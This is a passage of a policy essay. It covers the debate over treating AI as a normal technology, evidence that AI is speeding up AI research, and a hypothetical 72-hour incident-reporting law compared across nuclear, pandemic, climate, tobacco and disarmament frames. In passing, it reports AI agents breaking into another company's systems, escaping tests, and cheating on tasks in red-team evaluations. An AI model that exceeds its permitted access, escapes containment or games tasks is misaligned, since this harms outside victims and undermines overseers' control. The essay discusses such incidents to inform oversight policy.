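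### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the nuclear frame and the idea that AI needs exceptional rules. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that nobody treats as a separate species. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. "Normal" is also a frame, and Watters, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), treats it as a rhetorical choice.

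Their best-known argument, about jobs, is that a new AI ability affects the economy slowly because companies first have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. This does not apply to misuse, since a criminal doesn't have to reorganise anything. On misuse, they argue in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defenders can benefit from the same abilities as attackers. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders used them so heavily that software became safer. They acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while early in the internet's history, and that teenagers brought down major websites.

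Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on who can have AI. Resilience includes screening DNA orders, helping hospitals and power companies find their own software flaws, and paying people who report such flaws. They regard a government measure as extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that keeping AI from spreading would require more and more extraordinary measures, including limits on open-weight models and perhaps on paid access, and would gain a few months at most. They acknowledge that governments have been poor at the ordinary work that resilience requires.

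The main objection from 2026 is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which found the company improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, and calculates that if the effect compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year.

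In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) compares AI development to mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Patel thinks AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because developers want whatever makes a model work better and can check that by experiment, without a new theory.

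Defenders of the normal view have two replies. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a test in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers clearly rejected them, which suggests that open-ended research is harder to automate than tasks with checkable answers. Narayanan also notes that AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but what customers get has not improved nearly as fast. Both points are fair, but people made similar ones about mathematics not long before the breakthroughs there.

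The normal view now also has an exception. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In September, Narayanan wrote that human control could fail in a fully closed loop, where AI improves AI without people, and that this loop is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Casar's proposed ban on AI that builds better AI is similar, though it comes from the opposite camp.

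A second difficulty is that resilience depends on each harm being small enough to learn from, as computer viruses were. Faster progress would make this problem worse. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 works well against fraud but not against engineered pandemics, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the related claim that people can control advanced AI without making sure that it shares their aims. If that claim is wrong, better software security would not be enough. But DNA screening and safer hospital computers are worth paying for whichever side is right, so advocates of strict control lose nothing by supporting them.

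### One proposal, argued six ways

Holding the proposal fixed makes it easier to see what a frame adds. Suppose a law required every developer of a frontier model to tell a government agency within 72 hours if its AI injures someone, breaks into a computer system or escapes from a test, and the agency passed the technical details on to other developers. California's 2025 law already requires reports of critical incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so it may not have covered the July break-in.

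| Frame | The argument for reporting | The reply it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Moscow kept quiet about Chernobyl for two days, and within months governments had a treaty on early warning | Why show China our weak points? |
| Pandemic | Doctors must report measles so that officials can stop an outbreak early | One company's software fault isn't contagious |
| Climate | Countries report their emissions so that everyone can see the trend | Incidents aren't tonnes, so the total means nothing |
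| Tobacco | Cigarette companies hid what they knew for decades | These companies publish warnings about their own products |
| Disarmament | States report their stocks of landmines, and campaigners count the victims | So reporting is the first step to a ban |
| None | OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had broken into another company, and its rivals run similar tests | What counts as serious, and who sees the reports? |

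The Chernobyl comparison gives the best reason to tell foreign governments about an AI incident, since they may need time to protect themselves. But the world found out about Chernobyl because instruments at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation, and nothing comparable would reveal an AI incident. A duty on governments to report is therefore useless unless companies have to report too, and the notification treaty adopted after Chernobyl contains no model for a duty on companies.

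Disease reporting is a more useful comparison in practice. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, despite its title, describes two things that AI reporting lacks, mandatory standards for what to report and well-known bodies to receive the reports. But the comparison obscures a company's reason to keep quiet, which a doctor reporting measles doesn't have.

The climate frame can help advocates explain why reports of minor incidents are worth collecting, since only a long record shows whether agents are getting better behaved. But it also makes the total number of incidents look more meaningful than it is. If incidents tripled while agents did ten times as much work, the rate per task would have fallen by 70%, so companies would also have to report how much their agents were used.

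Only the tobacco frame explains why reporting should be compulsory. But it makes every report look like a confession, and the opposite approach persuaded pilots to come forward. It also doesn't fit a company that was slow to notice its own incident. The disarmament frame includes the people harmed and gives outsiders a role in counting them. However, it would lose the support of companies that might accept reporting but would fight anything that looked like a step towards prohibition.

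Without a frame, the advocate has to defend each of the claims that serious incidents happen, that other developers could use the details, and that companies won't share enough of them voluntarily. The last is the easiest to attack, because the July incident became public without a reporting law requiring it, and METR has published a brief independent investigation of what the agents did. The advocate can answer that the July incident had a victim outside OpenAI, whereas outsiders might not hear of an escape that harmed no one. California alleges that agents had already escaped in the preceding weeks and that OpenAI missed the signs.

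This version gives a listener who doesn't follow AI little reason to care, but the replies to it are about the law itself, including what counts as serious. If the law covered every case of an agent cheating on a task, even the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests would flood the agency with reports. Legislators would have to define an incident by its consequences, such as a break-in or an injury, and add escapes from tests because those can be serious before anyone is hurt.
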